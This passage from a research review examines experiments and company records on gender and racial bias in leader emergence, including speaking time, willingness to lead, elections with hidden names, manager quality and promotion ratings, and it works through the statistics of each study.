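The first repeated the 2008 method with 735 people. Participants read an interview with someone at a fictional company and then guessed that person's race. They guessed White 83% of the time for a leader and 78% for an employee, a gap that could easily be chance, though the result does not rule out a modest effect. In one condition, participants read that half the workforce was White, and 92% guessed that the person was White, whether leader or employee. That left little room for the rate to be higher for leaders.

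The second experiment measured people's associations between race and leadership without mentioning race to them. The researchers blended the faces of 100 White men and 100 Black men into one ambiguous face, then added random visual noise to produce 300 pairs of slightly different faces. Some participants picked the face in each pair that looked more like a leader, and others picked the one that looked more like a follower. The researchers averaged the chosen faces into one image of a leader and one of a follower. New participants, who did not know where the images came from, rated the leader image 4.49 and the follower image 3.55 on average, on a scale from 1 (very Black) to 7 (very White).

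In the third experiment, people chose, from a list of 99 traits, the ten that best fit the American stereotype of either leaders or followers. An earlier group had rated each trait on a seven-point scale for how stereotypically White it seemed. The traits chosen for leaders averaged 4.60, and those chosen for followers averaged 4.00. About half of this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for people describing leaders more positively.

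Petsko and Rosette conclude that the association has survived and has only become harder to detect. The change of method may explain the difference between their experiments, but some of it may come from a negative stereotype of followers. Their first experiment compared leaders with employees, while the other two compared leaders with followers, whom participants most often described as naïve, suggestible and low in intelligence. An indirect comparison of leaders with ordinary employees would help to settle the matter.

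Other indirect studies had results similar to Petsko and Rosette's. In *Think leader, think white?*, Gündemir, Homan and colleagues (2014) used a reaction-time test and found that both White-majority and ethnic minority participants responded faster when White names appeared with leadership roles. In *The look of a leader*, Sun, Slepian and Akinola (2025) used the noisy-face method in 15 studies with 3,929 people, who pictured leaders as more White and more male than followers. Black and female faces also had to look likable to seem leader-like. According to Columbia Business School's *The Look of a Leader* (2025), the bias was strongest when the starting face gave no clue to race or gender.

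Many Americans probably still picture a leader as White, at least in contrast to a follower. It is less clear whether they rate a Black leader lower than a White one for the same performance, because Obenauer and Kalsher did not replicate the 2008 finding that they do. Raters may hide a bias when a text states the leader's race, but that possibility is not evidence of bias.

The evidence on race is also much narrower than the evidence on gender. Koenig's team combined dozens of studies from many countries, while the experiments on Whiteness are few, and most are recent and American. Petsko and Rosette's ambiguous face was a blend of men's faces only, and raters placed it between Black and White. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence about Asian or Hispanic leaders, or about how race and gender combine for a Black woman.

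### East Asians and South Asians in the United States

Broad racial categories can also hide differences within them. In *Why East Asians but not South Asians are underrepresented in leadership positions in the United States* (2020), Lu, Nisbett and Morris reported nine studies with 11,030 people, using records of chief executives, surveys in large companies, student elections and nominations, and experiments. East Asians were less likely than White people to reach leadership positions, and South Asians were more likely to.

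Of the three explanations the researchers considered, assertiveness fit best. East Asians scored lower on it than South Asians, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap between the two groups. Prejudice did not fit, because South Asians faced more of it than East Asians, and motivation did not fit, because the two groups were equally keen to work and to lead. Lu and co-authors concluded that the problem is a mismatch between East Asian habits of communication and American ideas of how a leader should talk.

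In Lu's account, people behave differently and the group rewards the more assertive style, whereas Eric and Erica did the same thing in the sales meeting and got different credit. Blind ratings of what each person said would therefore leave the gap Lu describes in place. Whether that gap counts as bias depends on whether assertiveness helps the group. If it does not, the group is overlooking good leaders because they are quiet.

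The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people may become more assertive once others start treating them as leaders. Colleagues' ratings of assertiveness could also reflect their stereotypes of East Asians.

If a team-formation tool records only "Asian", a check for bias can miss a disadvantage for East Asians because an advantage for South Asians offsets it in the average.

### Who seems well connected

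People also judge colleagues by their place in the office network. A broker, someone who links people who would otherwise have no contact, hears news early and can decide whom to introduce to whom. Others may take brokerage as a sign of influence if they notice it.

*Just Like a Woman?* (Brands and Kilduff, 2014) compared the friendship network in one organisation with colleagues' beliefs about it. Even after accounting for people's actual positions in the network, colleagues were more likely to see men than women as brokers, the people who connect others. A woman could therefore connect her colleagues without being recognised for it.

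Across three studies using experiments and surveys, Brands, Menges and Kilduff (2015) found that women leaders seemed less charismatic than men when people believed that a team's advice flowed through one or a few members. When people believed that everyone consulted everyone else, men were at a disadvantage. This fits role congruity theory. A single figure for bias against women leaders would be misleading, because the direction of the bias can reverse depending on how people think a team shares advice.

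These findings matter for tools that map an organisation's informal leaders. A tool that asks employees who connects different departments will collect misperceptions as well as knowledge. Message records avoid this error but cannot show whether a message carried useful advice.

### What a short scenario leaves out

A scenario study can measure the initial judgement but not the self-confirming process that expectation states theory describes, because the listener's low opinion of Erica has no effect on what she says next.

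Raters also do not get to know the person. A participant who has read one page about a leader knows little beyond the label and a few sentences, while someone who has worked with Ana for six months has seen her solve problems. A single rating cannot show whether that experience would correct the first impression or reinforce it.

Effect sizes are also easy to misread, because a small bias in individual judgements can become a larger one in the group's decision. Suppose Ana and David are equally good candidates, and each of three teammates independently votes for David with a probability of 55%. David wins 57% of the time. With nine voters, he wins 62% of the time. In a real group, the votes would not be independent, and members might persuade one another in either direction. A scenario study can estimate the 55%, but an experiment with real groups is needed to find out how that bias affects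 who is chosen.

Scenario studies can show that a label affects who is judged to be a leader, but not how much of the gap in a real organisation it explains, because they give the people being compared the same behaviour. In most teams, people differ in how much they talk, what they know and whether they want to lead.

### A team with a fictional manager

Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, ran an online trial in which 556 US adults had to spot a robber among five cartoon suspects. Each participant first tried the puzzle alone, then discussed it by text chat in a team of three. Each team had a manager labelled as human or AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager would supposedly award £0.50 to the best player.

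No manager existed, and the program chose the winner at random, so any difference in ratings came from the label, the result or chance. Participants used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate the manager's trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and their own willingness to work with a similar manager again.

Winners thought much better of their managers than losers did. Cui and Yasseri also report that winners gave male managers more credit, but the statistical support for this is weak. In their regressions, winners' ratings of the other five types of manager did not differ significantly from their ratings of a male human manager.

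The pattern is clearer among losers. The table shows how their fairness ratings differed from those of winners with a male human manager, among people who thought they had contributed as much as their teammates. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Manager's label | Women who lost | Men who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Female AI | −3.5* | −2.9* |
| Female human | −2.2* | −2.6* |
| AI, gender unspecified | −3.6* | −2.0* |
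| Human, gender unspecified | −2.3* | −0.7 |
| Male AI | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Male human | −1.6 | −1.5 |

Losers were hardest on female managers and easier on male ones, and the other three ratings show much the same pattern. The asterisks mark differences between each group of losers and a group of winners, so they do not prove a gender gap. A test of bias has to compare losers under a female manager with losers under a male one. Cui and Yasseri report that the ratings given by men who lost differed significantly by type of manager, but they report no such result for women. Dividing the sample by manager, result and participant's gender also leaves only about 27 losers in each group, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

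Cui and Yasseri suggest exploring gender-neutral designs to reduce bias, but women who lost marked down the AI of unspecified gender as severely as the female one. If the figures are right, a male label protected the AI manager, and removing gender labels would not give every system the same protection.

This trial also defined the AI's gender in an unusual way. Participants read that the AI had learned only from groups of men or only from groups of women. Some may have objected to the supposed training data, so the result may not apply to an assistant that merely has a woman's name or voice.

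The trial is more relevant to how people receive decisions from software than to leader emergence, which it does not measure because the team had no say in who managed it. Among losers, those who rated their own contribution above their teammates' were especially critical of the award. For women, each extra point of self-rated contribution lowered the fairness rating by about 0.75 with a human manager and about 0.44 with an AI manager. For men, the drop was about 0.4 with either manager. All of them were judging the same random draw. If an organisation tests a team-formation tool by asking users whether it was fair, their answers may likewise mainly reflect whether they got the team they wanted.

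## Group experiments on speaking time, candidacy and votes

Group experiments can show how people come to behave differently in the first place, which rating studies leave out. Researchers give strangers a task and record who speaks, who wants to lead and who gets the votes. They have less control than in rating studies, because a woman who gets fewer votes than a man may also have spoken less or wanted the job less. Much of the disagreement over these experiments is about which of those differences to adjust for before attributing the remaining gap in votes to bias.

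### The gap across 136 studies

*Gender and leadership emergence* (Badura, Grijalva and colleagues, 2018) combined 136 studies with more than 19,000 participants in laboratories, businesses and classrooms. Men emerged as leaders more often than women. The gap shrank over the 59 years the studies cover but did not close.

To explain the gap, the researchers combined results on each step from gender to leader emergence. On average, men score higher on assertiveness and dominance, and women score higher on warmth and cooperation. Assertive people participate more in group discussions, and people who participate more are more likely to emerge as leaders. Even at the same level of participation, assertive people are more likely to emerge as leaders and warm people are less likely to.

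This does not show that the groups were unbiased. In *Men still more likely than women to be perceived as leaders* (Biddle, 2018), Grijalva says that sensitivity and concern for others make someone less likely to be seen as a leader, although these qualities make leaders effective. A group could therefore treat an assertive man and an assertive woman the same and still choose a poor leader. The order of the causal chain is also an assumption, because people may become more assertive after others start deferring to them, as expectation states theory predicts.

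The gap was largest in the first 20 minutes and smaller in groups that met more than once, while group size and age had no effect. This suggests that a group's first ranking does not always last. But the comparison is between studies, and a class that works together for a term differs from a one-off laboratory group in more than time. Grijalva recommends that employers interview each candidate several times. This is a reasonable guess, though interviewers usually see candidates one at a time and do not work alongside them.

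A ten-minute discussion between strangers, which is what some of the best-controlled experiments use, may therefore show the gap near its widest.

### Two tests of speaking time

The "babble hypothesis" holds that the amount people say, not its quality, determines who emerges as a leader. MacLaren and colleagues tested it with 256 students in 33 groups of four to ten. Each group had ten minutes to plan and an hour to play a military or business computer simulation, with one randomly chosen member operating the controls. After each phase, everyone named between one and five people as leaders.

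Students who spoke longer received more nominations, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality, gender, knowledge of the game and who had the controls. MacLaren told Dolan (2021), in *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be…*, that men received on average an extra vote just for being men, and that the effect was larger for the person with the most votes. No observable difference in the quality of participation seemed to explain this advantage. The groups averaged just under eight people, so an extra vote means roughly one more teammate in seven named a man as leader.

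MacLaren cautioned that speaking time may matter in itself, or it may go along with something else that listeners respond to, such as posture, tone of voice or interrupting. MacLaren also pointed to other research in which groups did worse when a few members did most of the talking.

Loignon and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling with babble?*, ran a similar test with 198 students in 38 teams, using a simulated Mount Everest expedition. Speaking time again increased a person's chance of emerging as leader. According to LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), the researchers found no significant difference between men and women who spoke for similar amounts of time.

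The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the 198 students were split evenly by gender, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. The tasks also differed. In the Everest simulation, each member had important information that nobody else had, so everyone had a reason to speak and to listen to their teammates. Expectation states theory predicts a smaller gender gap when each member is clearly useful to the task. Members of MacLaren's groups had less information for judging how useful their teammates were.

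### What controlling for speaking time leaves out

Comparing men and women who spoke for the same amount of time is useful for testing whether listeners give them equal credit, but it does not show whether men and women had the same chance of becoming leader.

Suppose every extra percentage point of a group's speaking time earns anyone 0.1 more nominations, whatever their gender. In an experiment in Zurich by Born, Ranehill and Sandberg, the average man spoke for 28.2% of his team's speaking time and the average woman for 22.7%, a difference of 5.5 points. The gap in nominations is then

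total gap = gap at equal speaking time + (difference in speaking share × nominations per point)

0.55 = 0 + 5.5 × 0.1

An analysis that controls for speaking time will correctly find no gender gap in nominations between men and women who spoke equally, but men still receive 0.55 more nominations each than women. Whether this is bias depends on why women spoke less. If their teammates talked over them, the whole gap comes from how the group treated women, and controlling for speaking time hides this. If the women knew less about the task or preferred to listen, most of the gap has other causes.

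A finding of no difference between men and women who speak for the same length of time can also hide bias against women. If a group often interrupts women, a woman may need unusual confidence to speak for as long as an ordinary man, so the women who do will be more confident than the men they are compared with. If confidence also wins nominations in other ways, such as through tone of voice, these women should receive more nominations than those men. Finding no difference could then mean that listeners' bias against the women roughly cancelled out the benefit of their confidence.

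Both research teams took steps to account for hidden traits of this kind. For instance, they assigned roles at random, so that some people spoke more for reasons unrelated to their personality. This makes the estimated effect of speaking time more credible, but it does not show how much of the difference in speaking time the group itself caused. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the gender gap with and without controlling for speaking time, and by recording interruptions and invitations to speak as well as minutes spoken.

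### Who wants to lead

Elections separate wanting to lead from being chosen. In *Gender and willingness to lead* (2022), Born, Ranehill and Sandberg randomly assigned students to teams of four with either three men and one woman or three women and one man. The experiment, described in detail in an earlier draft, *A man's world?* (2018), had 580 participants in 145 teams.

Each student first worked alone on a task called Lost at Sea. They imagined drifting in a life raft in the Atlantic and ranked ten items, such as a mirror and a container of water, by importance for survival. The researchers scored the answers against a ranking by survival experts. Each team then discussed the task for ten minutes and agreed on a joint ranking.

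The students then learned they would do a similar task, about surviving in a desert, but this time a leader would see everyone's answers and decide for the team. Each student rated how much they wanted to lead from 1 to 10, and the two who wanted it most became candidates. Everyone ranked their three teammates before learning who the candidates were, and only the votes of the two non-candidates counted. The leader received no extra pay, so every member stood to gain from choosing the most capable person.

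Men's willingness to lead averaged 7.27 and women's 5.63, a gap of 0.56 standard deviations. The most common answer was 10 among men and 1 among women. Men had done slightly better on the first task, but comparing men and women with the same rank in their team reduced the gap only from 1.63 to 1.58 points.

Women's willingness to lead averaged 6.0 when they were in the majority and 4.6 when they were alone with three men. Men were also somewhat more willing to lead in mostly female teams, although that difference could be due to chance. Being in a mostly female team raised women's willingness to lead but did not clearly narrow the gap with men.

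The gap fell by 45% when Born and colleagues adjusted for how well students thought they had done relative to their teammates, and by 64% when they adjusted instead for how many votes students expected. Scores on a test of how strongly teammates associated men with leadership accounted for almost none of the gap. These figures don't prove that students' beliefs caused the gap, because people who want to lead for other reasons may also expect more votes.

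Women's low expectations were partly accurate. Teammates ranked men 0.42 places higher in the election than women who had done equally well on the task. A woman who holds back because she expects this is reacting to the group as well as to her own doubts. In *The impact of gender composition in teams on women's desire to lead* (2022), Ranehill and Sandberg therefore warn that solutions aimed at individuals may not close the gap.

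### Where the Zurich women dropped out

The percentages in the 2018 draft convert into these head counts:

| Type of team | Gender | Members | Candidates | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three women, one man (69 teams) | Women | 207 | 91 | 41 |
| | Men | 69 | 47 | 28 |
| Three men, one woman (76 teams) | Women | 76 | 22 | 12 |
| | Men | 228 | 130 | 64 |

Men made up 51% of the members, 61% of the candidates and 63% of the leaders, so most of the gap had appeared by the candidacy stage. Men won 38 (55%) of the 69 contests between a man and a woman, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference.

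The voters showed bias by ranking men higher than equally able women. The women who ran were a selected group, perhaps those whose teammates had already shown them some respect. When women who expect few votes do not run, biased judgement leads to fewer women candidates rather than to women losing elections.

The teams were also poor at choosing their best member. After the election, the students who had lost gave the answer they would have submitted as leader, so the researchers could compare all four members. Only 33% of teams had elected the best one, and random choice would do so about 25% of the time. When the worst of the four was the only man in the team, he became leader 33% of the time, compared with 9% when the worst was the only woman.

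In male-majority teams, female leaders fell short of the team's best member by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 for male leaders. One would expect this if a woman had to be better than a man to get the role, but the finding is based on only 12 women.

### Splitting a leader's shortfall in two

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, adapted this election for groups that talked by text online. They recruited adults, mostly in the United Kingdom, and analysed 748 of them in groups of four. About half of each group were men, and nearly all the others were women. In some groups, members saw each other's chosen names, pronouns and avatars. In the others, everyone had a random animal alias, such as "Bear" or "Cat". The researchers also ran the same election with language models, but the human results can be read separately.

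Every participant did the leader's task alone, so the researchers knew afterwards who would have been the best choice. They defined the "optimal leader gap" as

gap = score of the best member − score of the elected leader

and gave each group's gap one of two labels:

- **Self-exclusion** equals the gap if the best member was not among the candidates, and 0 otherwise.
- **Peer-exclusion** equals the gap if the best member was a candidate but lost, and 0 otherwise.

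The two parts add up to the total. As in Zurich, the members who gave the two highest scores for willingness to lead became the candidates.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and David form a group and get these results.

| Member | Task score (out of 10) | Willingness to lead (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 |
| David | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 |

Ben and David become the candidates, and the group elects Ben. The gap is 8 − 6 = 2 points, or 25% of Ana's score. Because Ana was not a candidate, all of it counts as self-exclusion. If Ana had rated her willingness as 8, she would have replaced David on the ballot. If the group had still elected Ben, the whole 2-point gap would have counted as peer-exclusion.

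The method is simple and helps in choosing a remedy. For example, a rule that makes everyone eligible would remove self-exclusion but not peer-exclusion. But the labels can mislead. In the first version of the example, the voters could have elected David, who scored 7, so one of the two lost points is due to Ana's absence from the ballot and the other to the voters' choice. The formula counts both as self-exclusion. A finer method would compare the best member with the best candidate, and then the best candidate with the winner. This could only move some of the loss from self-exclusion to peer-exclusion.

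The term "self-exclusion" is also misleading because it suggests a free choice. Ana could rate her willingness at 8 and still miss the ballot because Ben and David both rated theirs at 9.

### What hiding names changed

With names visible, the elected leader scored on average 14.5% below the best member. Self-exclusion accounted for 5.0 points of this gap and peer-exclusion for 9.5. With aliases, the gap was 10.7%, as peer-exclusion fell by more than half to 4.2 points and self-exclusion rose slightly to 6.5. The significance tests reported with these figures compare people with language models, so they do not show whether the drop in peer-exclusion among people is larger than chance would produce.

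The winners' gender followed a similar pattern. Men won 57 of 88 elections with names visible (64.8%) and 54 of 99 with aliases (54.5%). Qian and colleagues found that only the share with names visible was significantly higher than one half, and concluded that hiding identity effectively reduces peer-exclusion.

That conclusion does not follow from those two tests. To find out whether aliases made a difference, one has to compare the two shares with each other. They differ by 10.2 percentage points and the standard error of the difference is 7.2 points, so

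z = 10.2 / 7.2 ≈ 1.4

A difference at least this large would turn up about 16% of the time if aliases had no effect, so it is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 24-point fall in the share of male leaders to a 4-point rise, so the results are compatible with aliases removing the whole male advantage or having no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, researchers would need about 360 groups in each condition, roughly four times as many as took part.

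Part of the difference may also come from who happened to be in the groups. With names visible, the best scorer was a man in 34 groups and someone else in 22, and in the other 32 a man tied with someone else. If every group had elected its best scorer and the ties had split evenly, men would have won 50 elections, or 57%, compared with 52% in the alias groups. Men therefore won about 8 percentage points more than their scores justified when names were visible and about 2.5 points more when they were not. Aliases still look helpful on this measure, but their estimated benefit shrinks from 10 points to between 5 and 6.

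Unlike the Zurich teams, these groups seem to have favoured men mainly at the vote. In elections where the candidates included both men and others, men won 50 of 76 when names were visible and 41 of 75 under aliases. The two experiments differ in many ways, including that the Zurich students talked face to face while these adults typed to strangers. Neither is large enough to show which stage matters more in general, and an organisation that wants to reduce bias in its own elections would need to record both stages.

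The clearest result is that men rated their willingness to lead higher than other participants did, whether teammates saw names or aliases. The ratings were 6.67 and 5.47 with names visible, and 6.44 and 5.62 with aliases, where the gap was still significant. People using aliases still know their own gender and bring past experience of how groups respond to them. This fits theories that attribute part of the gap to what people bring to the team, such as Trainer's account of different ideas about sharing leadership. The result is a problem for any remedy that relies on anonymity alone.

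Aliases are also an imprecise test of gender bias, because the names and avatars they replace can reveal ethnicity and class as well as gender. Aliases don't hide writing style either, and readers may still think a confident message comes from a man. Anonymity can also disadvantage minorities. Qian and colleagues cite research on job applications in which removing personal details reduced the hiring of minority candidates, because employers could no longer consider their circumstances. The stakes in the election were also low, and participants could have looked up the answers.

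### Measuring who leads well

In Lost at Sea, the best leader is by definition the person who knows most about surviving on a raft. That is a fair standard when one person answers on the group's behalf. But most leaders also have to divide up work, notice problems and keep people motivated, and the best individual worker may be bad at these things.

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, measured those abilities by their results. They recruited 555 people for an experiment at the University of Essex and put them into teams of one manager and two workers. Each team solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its overall score was its lowest score on any of the three types. The manager assigned the problems and could reassign them at any time. Only the manager could see the team's overall score, but had to ask the workers to find out which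 type of problem was holding it back.

Every manager led four different teams, assigned at random. The researchers had already tested everyone alone, so they could predict how a team should do from its members' skills:

team score = 0.21 × manager's skill + 0.27 × workers' skill + remainder

where skills and scores are in standard deviations. A manager's contribution is the average remainder over the four teams. Suppose a manager is one standard deviation above average in skill and leads workers who are one below. The predicted score is about −0.05. If the team scores 0.25, the remainder is 0.30. With remainders of 0.10, −0.20 and 0.40 in the other three teams, this manager's contribution is 0.15.

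Four teams are too few to score each person precisely. But managers had consistent effects, and their results in three rounds predicted how their team would do in the fourth. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, beyond the effect of everyone's individual skill. That is close to the effect of workers being one standard deviation more skilled.

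This measure does not depend on anyone's opinion of the manager, so biased ratings cannot distort it. Gender did not significantly predict contribution. Among managers chosen by lottery, the best predictors were a reasoning test and a resource-allocation game.

### Whether the keenest managers are the best

The experiment also tested the rule that both elections used to pick candidates. Before the group work, everyone rated how much they wanted to manage, from 1 to 10. The job went to the keenest people in about half the sessions and was assigned by lottery in the others.

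Teams with self-nominated managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams with lottery managers (95% interval from 0.27 lower to 0.02 higher, p = 0.09). After the researchers adjusted for the team's skills and other characteristics, the difference was about 0.10 and no longer significant even at the 10% level. The abstract of the 2026 journal version of *How do you identify a good manager?* states without qualification that people who select themselves perform worse. The 2025 figures come close to ruling out any benefit from choosing the people who most want to manage, but they don't establish that doing so is harmful.

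If eagerness does not identify better managers, dropping a rule that admits only the keenest candidates would not make managers worse. Such a rule does disadvantage women, who on average say they are less eager to manage. In the Essex sample, women rated their wish to manage about half a point lower than men with similar skills and personalities did, though the difference was only borderline significant.

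Overconfidence may explain why eagerness to manage is a poor guide to managerial skill. People who wanted to manage overrated their performance more than others did, and men overrated theirs more than women did. Among self-nominated managers, those who rated their people skills highest tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. They also contributed less to their teams.

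Weidmann and colleagues estimate that managers chosen by their score on the resource-allocation game would be 0.7 standard deviations better than managers chosen by self-nomination. This is probably too high, because they used the same 90 lottery managers to find which tests predicted success and to estimate the gain from using them. The setting was also artificial, with managers spending about 15 minutes with each team. Nobody had voted for the managers, so the experiment cannot show how a team would respond to a leader it had chosen itself.

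### Talking and leading

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) reports a second experiment, which connects this measure with speaking time. Each of 249 leaders worked with six different teams of three people on puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. The clues were spread among the members, so the leader had to draw them out. Leaders one standard deviation above average in leadership skill solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below average solved 10%.

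The number of words a leader used was not associated with success. Good leaders asked more questions, and people in their teams took turns speaking more often. Gender was again unrelated to performance, and overconfident people were again keener to lead. Together with the babble experiments, this suggests that groups reward people for talking more, but that talking more does not make them better leaders. The comparison is indirect, though, because no experiment measured both nominations and contribution in the same teams.

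The same leaders also solved similar puzzles with followers played by AI agents. Their scores with AI and human followers correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for measurement error. Using AI followers could make the method practical for employers, who can rarely assign a manager to six random teams. However, leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human followers but not with AI ones, so a test with AI followers may undervalue people whose strength is encouraging others.

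## Field experiments and organisational records

The groups in those experiments were mostly strangers who worked together for minutes or hours, and the gap in leader emergence tends to be widest early on. In workplaces and long courses, people know one another for months and have grades, pay or grants at stake. But researchers seldom control who joins a team or gets a job in these settings, so a gap in an organisation's records may reflect people's choices or roles as well as bias. Two experiments avoid much of this problem because the researchers randomly assigned students to teams that worked together for a semester.

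### Teams that lasted a semester

*Strength in Numbers?* (Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments. One took place in a selective accounting programme at a private US university, where 28% of the students were women. The researchers randomly placed the women in teams of five that had either one woman or three. The 75 mixed teams, with 371 students in the analysis, attended classes, wrote assignments and studied for exams together. The other experiment took place in a general course where women made up 64% of the participants, with 850 students in 145 mixed teams of six that had either two women or four.

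After each team had discussed a survival task, every member privately named the most influential person and voted for a spokesperson, who might win the team an extra $50. The ballot listed everyone, so self-exclusion could not keep a good candidate off it. Monthly surveys also asked who had been most influential in the team's work generally. The researchers scored each team by

votes per woman = women's share of the votes ÷ women's share of the team

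A score of 1 means that women received votes in proportion to their numbers. The score for influence on the task was lower when women were in the minority than when they were in the majority, by 0.44 in the accounting teams and 0.29 in the general course. Women in the minority also received fewer votes for spokesperson, with gaps of 0.34 and 0.23 respectively, although the accounting result was only borderline significant. Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) report the same main findings in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

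Men in mostly female teams did not face the same disadvantage. In the general course, 7% of women in mostly male teams received the most influence votes in their team, compared with 29% of men in mostly female teams. For spokesperson, the figures were 9% and 37%. If gender made no difference, each figure would be about 17%, or slightly more because of ties.

The women had less actual influence as well as less perceived influence. The researchers measured actual influence by finding the member whose private ranking was closest to the team's final one. In mostly male teams, that person was a woman 39% of the time and a man 80% of the time, counting ties for both. Four men have more chances than two women to come closest, so it is fairer to compare men and women in the same position. When men were the minority, one of them had the most influence in 56% of teams, compared with 39% when women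 were the minority. For majorities, the figures were 80% for men and 64% for women. The women's private rankings were no less accurate than the men's, so accuracy cannot explain the gap in mostly male teams.

Women also contributed to the gap in votes. In mostly male teams, men and women voted for women at almost the same low rate. Women voted for themselves less often than expected from their numbers. Men voted for themselves about as often as expected, and for other men more often than expected.

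Women did not take significantly fewer speaking turns in mostly male teams. Men who spoke more or performed better in those teams tended to gain influence, but women who did so did not seem to. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign anyone to speak more or perform better.

Because assignment was random, similar women ended up in both kinds of team, so the experiment shows that a team's gender mix affects how much influence women have. It does not show how much of the effect comes from teammates' judgements and how much from women behaving differently when men outnumber them.

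Women's influence did not consistently increase over time. In the accounting teams, women in the minority scored 0.38 for general influence in the first month, against 0.82 for women in the majority, but the gap had disappeared by the fourth month. There was no such improvement on the survival task, and in the general course women's scores did not improve between the first month and the second. Teammates in the accounting programme may have come to recognise the women's strong records, though Karpowitz and colleagues say the trend there could also be an anomaly.

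### A leader chosen by lot

Halfway through the general course, the researchers assigned each team a leader. They chose the leader's gender at random and then picked a member of that gender at random. Everyone knew the choice was random. The leader's duties were mostly administrative, such as making sure the team handed in its work on time.

Women's influence in mostly male teams rose sharply when the leader was a woman, and the difference between mostly male and mostly female teams was no longer statistically significant. When the leader was a man, the scores on the survival task did not change significantly. Of the votes that went to women in mostly male teams with a female leader, the leader received 84% for spokesperson but only 48% for influence, so the other woman benefited as well.

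Because the leader was chosen at random, teammates had no good reason to think the leader more competent. Expectation states theory can still explain the result, because a formal title can itself lead people to expect more of someone. The title may also have given the leader more to do, and so more chances to contribute. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In the third month, women's scores for general influence were 0.31 higher in teams led by a woman than in those led by a man. In the fourth month, the difference was 0.18 and borderline significant.

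Changing who leads a team may also be easier than changing its gender mix. In a class of 100 students with 28 women, putting three women in every mixed team of five would leave eleven of the twenty teams with one woman or none. Appointing more women as leaders avoids this problem, although Karpowitz and colleagues warn that reserving all leader roles for women might cause a backlash.

### Turning votes into a penalty

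Women's votes could rise in a mostly female team even if each member's bias stayed the same, simply because there are fewer men to beat. To separate the two effects, Karpowitz and colleagues built a model of voting. It gives every member a performance score from the same normal distribution, whatever their gender, and assumes that everyone sees these scores perfectly. Members then subtract a penalty, d, from each woman's score. A man votes for a woman only if

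her performance − d > the best man's performance

Women also subtract a separate penalty from their own score before deciding whether to vote for themselves. The researchers simulated many teams with different values of d to find the value that reproduced the observed votes. For influence on the survival task, d was 0.67 standard deviations in mostly male teams and 0.25 in mostly female ones.

In a team of one woman and four men, the woman would be the best performer 20% of the time, but with a penalty of 0.67 she would win the men's votes only about 8% of the time. In the general course, a female leader cut the penalty in mostly male teams from about 0.7 to 0.3.

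Since d fell by more than half in mostly female teams, the extra votes came partly from a change in how individuals voted. But men's scores on a standard sexism questionnaire did not vary with the team's gender mix or the leader's gender, which suggests that the teams changed people's behaviour but not their beliefs.

A serious weakness of the model is that anything its assumptions cannot explain counts as discrimination. If women argued less forcefully when men outnumbered them, the resulting loss of votes would increase d. The penalty therefore usefully summarises the size of the gap in votes, but does not directly measure prejudice.

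### Ratings of performance and potential

Many companies ask managers to judge which employees could do a bigger job in future. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied the records of 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Each year, supervisors rated their staff as low, medium or high on both current performance and future potential. The company used the resulting grid, known as a Nine Box, to help draw up lists of candidates for vacancies. In a talk on the research, Shue (2022) called potential "fundamentally imagined and subjective".

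At one company, women were 7% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. The company promoted 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women each year. Differences in potential ratings accounted for about 0.9 percentage points of that 1.6-point gap.

The researchers tested whether the lower ratings were accurate forecasts by comparing men and women who had received the same ratings. The women went on to get slightly higher performance ratings the next year, whether they stayed in the same job or won a promotion. Even so, managers again rated the women's potential lower.

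Performance ratings are also subjective, and managers might have inflated the women's. But *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025) also covers 1,062 employees who had both sales figures and ratings. The women sold more per hour relative to their targets than the men and received higher performance ratings but lower potential ratings.

The researchers also tested several explanations based on choice or role:

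- **Turning down promotions.** The company did not record offers, so some women may have refused them. This probably matters for jobs in another state, which women were 62% less likely to take up than men. Potential ratings explained only 12% of that gap. For promotions within the same state, which were 90% of the total, women were 10% less likely to move up, and potential ratings explained 77% of the gap.
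- **Leaving or taking leave.** Women were less likely than men to quit. They took more leave, but only about 0.05 extra months a year, while managers would have had to expect about four extra months to justify the difference in potential ratings.
- **Different jobs.** When the researchers compared people at the same job level, the gap in potential ratings shrank from about 0.08 points to 0.06 on the three-point scale. Part of the gap therefore goes with job level, but job level is itself the result of earlier promotions.

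Managers may also use potential ratings to keep people. After losing a promotion to a colleague, men were 32% more likely than usual to leave, and women 12% more likely. Employees the company thought likely to leave got higher potential ratings the following year, although they did not perform better. By the 2025 estimates, these higher ratings account for 12% to 14% of the gender gap in potential ratings. *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) names strategic retention and stereotyping as the two mechanisms behind the gap.

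The study covers one company, and promotion is not the same as leader emergence. But the same supervisors rated performance and potential at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the difference between the two ratings to how well the supervisors knew their staff.

### Records of who talks to whom

People also attribute promotion gaps to men networking more or spending more time with bosses. Harvard Business Review's *A Study Used Sensors to Show That Men and Women Are Treated Differently* (2017) describes a test of this at a large multinational firm, where women were 35–40% of entry-level staff but only 20% of the two most senior levels. The researchers collected four months of email and meeting records for hundreds of employees in one office and gave 100 of them badges that tracked in-person contact with colleagues.

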